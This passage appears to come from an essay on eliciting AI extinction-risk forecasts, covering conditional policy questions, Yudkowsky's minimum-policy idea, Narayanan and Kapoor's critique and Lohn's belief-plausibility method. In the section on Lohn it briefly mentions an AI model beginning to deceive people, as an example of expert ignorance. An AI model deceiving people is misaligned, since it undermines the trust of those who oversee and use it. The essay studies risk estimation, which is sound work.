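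If one group, perhaps superforecasters, did prove better at predicting legislation, readers could use its probability that a policy will be adopted. They could combine this with risk estimates, conditional on whether the policy is adopted, from people who know the technology, such as AI researchers. The result would be only approximate, because a researcher's estimate of the risk given a treaty depends partly on her view of when governments sign treaties.

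For the conditional risks, organisers could also ask about milder outcomes with nearer dates, such as the chance of a serious AI accident by 2035 under each state of the law. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, avoids the long wait for outcomes by scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so forecasters can start from those and adjust them slightly. The range of answers might then narrow even if nobody has learned anything new.

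### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that they think would prevent extinction. An answer such as "nothing" or "a worldwide halt" shows how dangerous someone thinks AI is without requiring them to predict whether any government will adopt that policy.

Critics on LessWrong objected that the question treats risk as all-or-nothing, although every policy leaves some probability of extinction. They also asked whose policy it meant, and whether any single policy is necessary if several would work. One compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. A defender thought this criticism was too fussy, since someone can say a door needs a new hinge without giving the probability that the hinge will fix it. But the effect of a new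 hinge is easy to predict because people have repaired many doors.

The organisers choose the three states of the law, and a forecaster may think that even the strictest is far too weak. A final question could fix most of this problem by asking for the least restrictive response that would bring the risk down to 5% or less. The question would also specify which governments would carry out the response.

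### Whether the numbers are worth having

Like the Cosmos Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the numbers are guesses, supported by neither past cases nor a theory like the one for asteroid impacts. The guesses also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

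They think forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful, because these events are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build up a track record. The same is true of whether a legislature passes a law, so their objections to forecasting apply almost entirely to the conditional risks, not the adoption probabilities. They also want forecasters to explain how they reached every forecast, and separate answers provide at least some of that explanation.

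Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the risk with and without a policy, which they think nobody can estimate. One of their readers objected that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and asked whether policies ought to help in that case as well as if the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the direction of an effect is easier to argue about than its size, and that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. The first reply is reasonable, and a survey could easily ask for the direction alone. The second is about how a government should act when the evidence is poor, and isn't a reason to think that the risk is low.

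The objection is strongest when someone treats the 30% as a measurement. It is weaker when someone uses the answers to find out what two people disagree about, because that works even if both are wrong.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) makes a different proposal in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn thinks probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

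Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers give three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25% could therefore come from an expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0, who claims to know everything relevant, or from one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who claims to know almost nothing. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration could even have the same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005, and still give probabilities 250 times apart, although Lohn doubts that their certainty was actually the same.

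The conversion rule matters a great deal when ignorance is high. Under another common rule, which splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the second expert's probability would be 49.9% instead of 25%.

Combining several experts' views is also awkward. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are unsure about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard method gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, and another gives 4.2% for both. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also admits that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities, and sees clearer communication as the main benefit of his approach.

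His three numbers still mix ignorance about AI with ignorance about politics. He gives examples of both, saying that experts don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would react. The questionnaire could separate the two by asking for the lowest and highest defensible answer to each part. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a treaty is between 10% and 70%, the risk with one is between 5% and 20%, and the risk without one is between 20% and 60%. Her overall risk estimate could then range from 9.5% to 56%. If she learned that the chance of a treaty was exactly 40%, the range would shrink to 14–44%. If she learned instead that the two risks were 12.5% and 40%, the middles of her ranges, it would shrink to about 21–37%. Research on the technology could therefore narrow her estimate more than a perfect forecast of the politics would.
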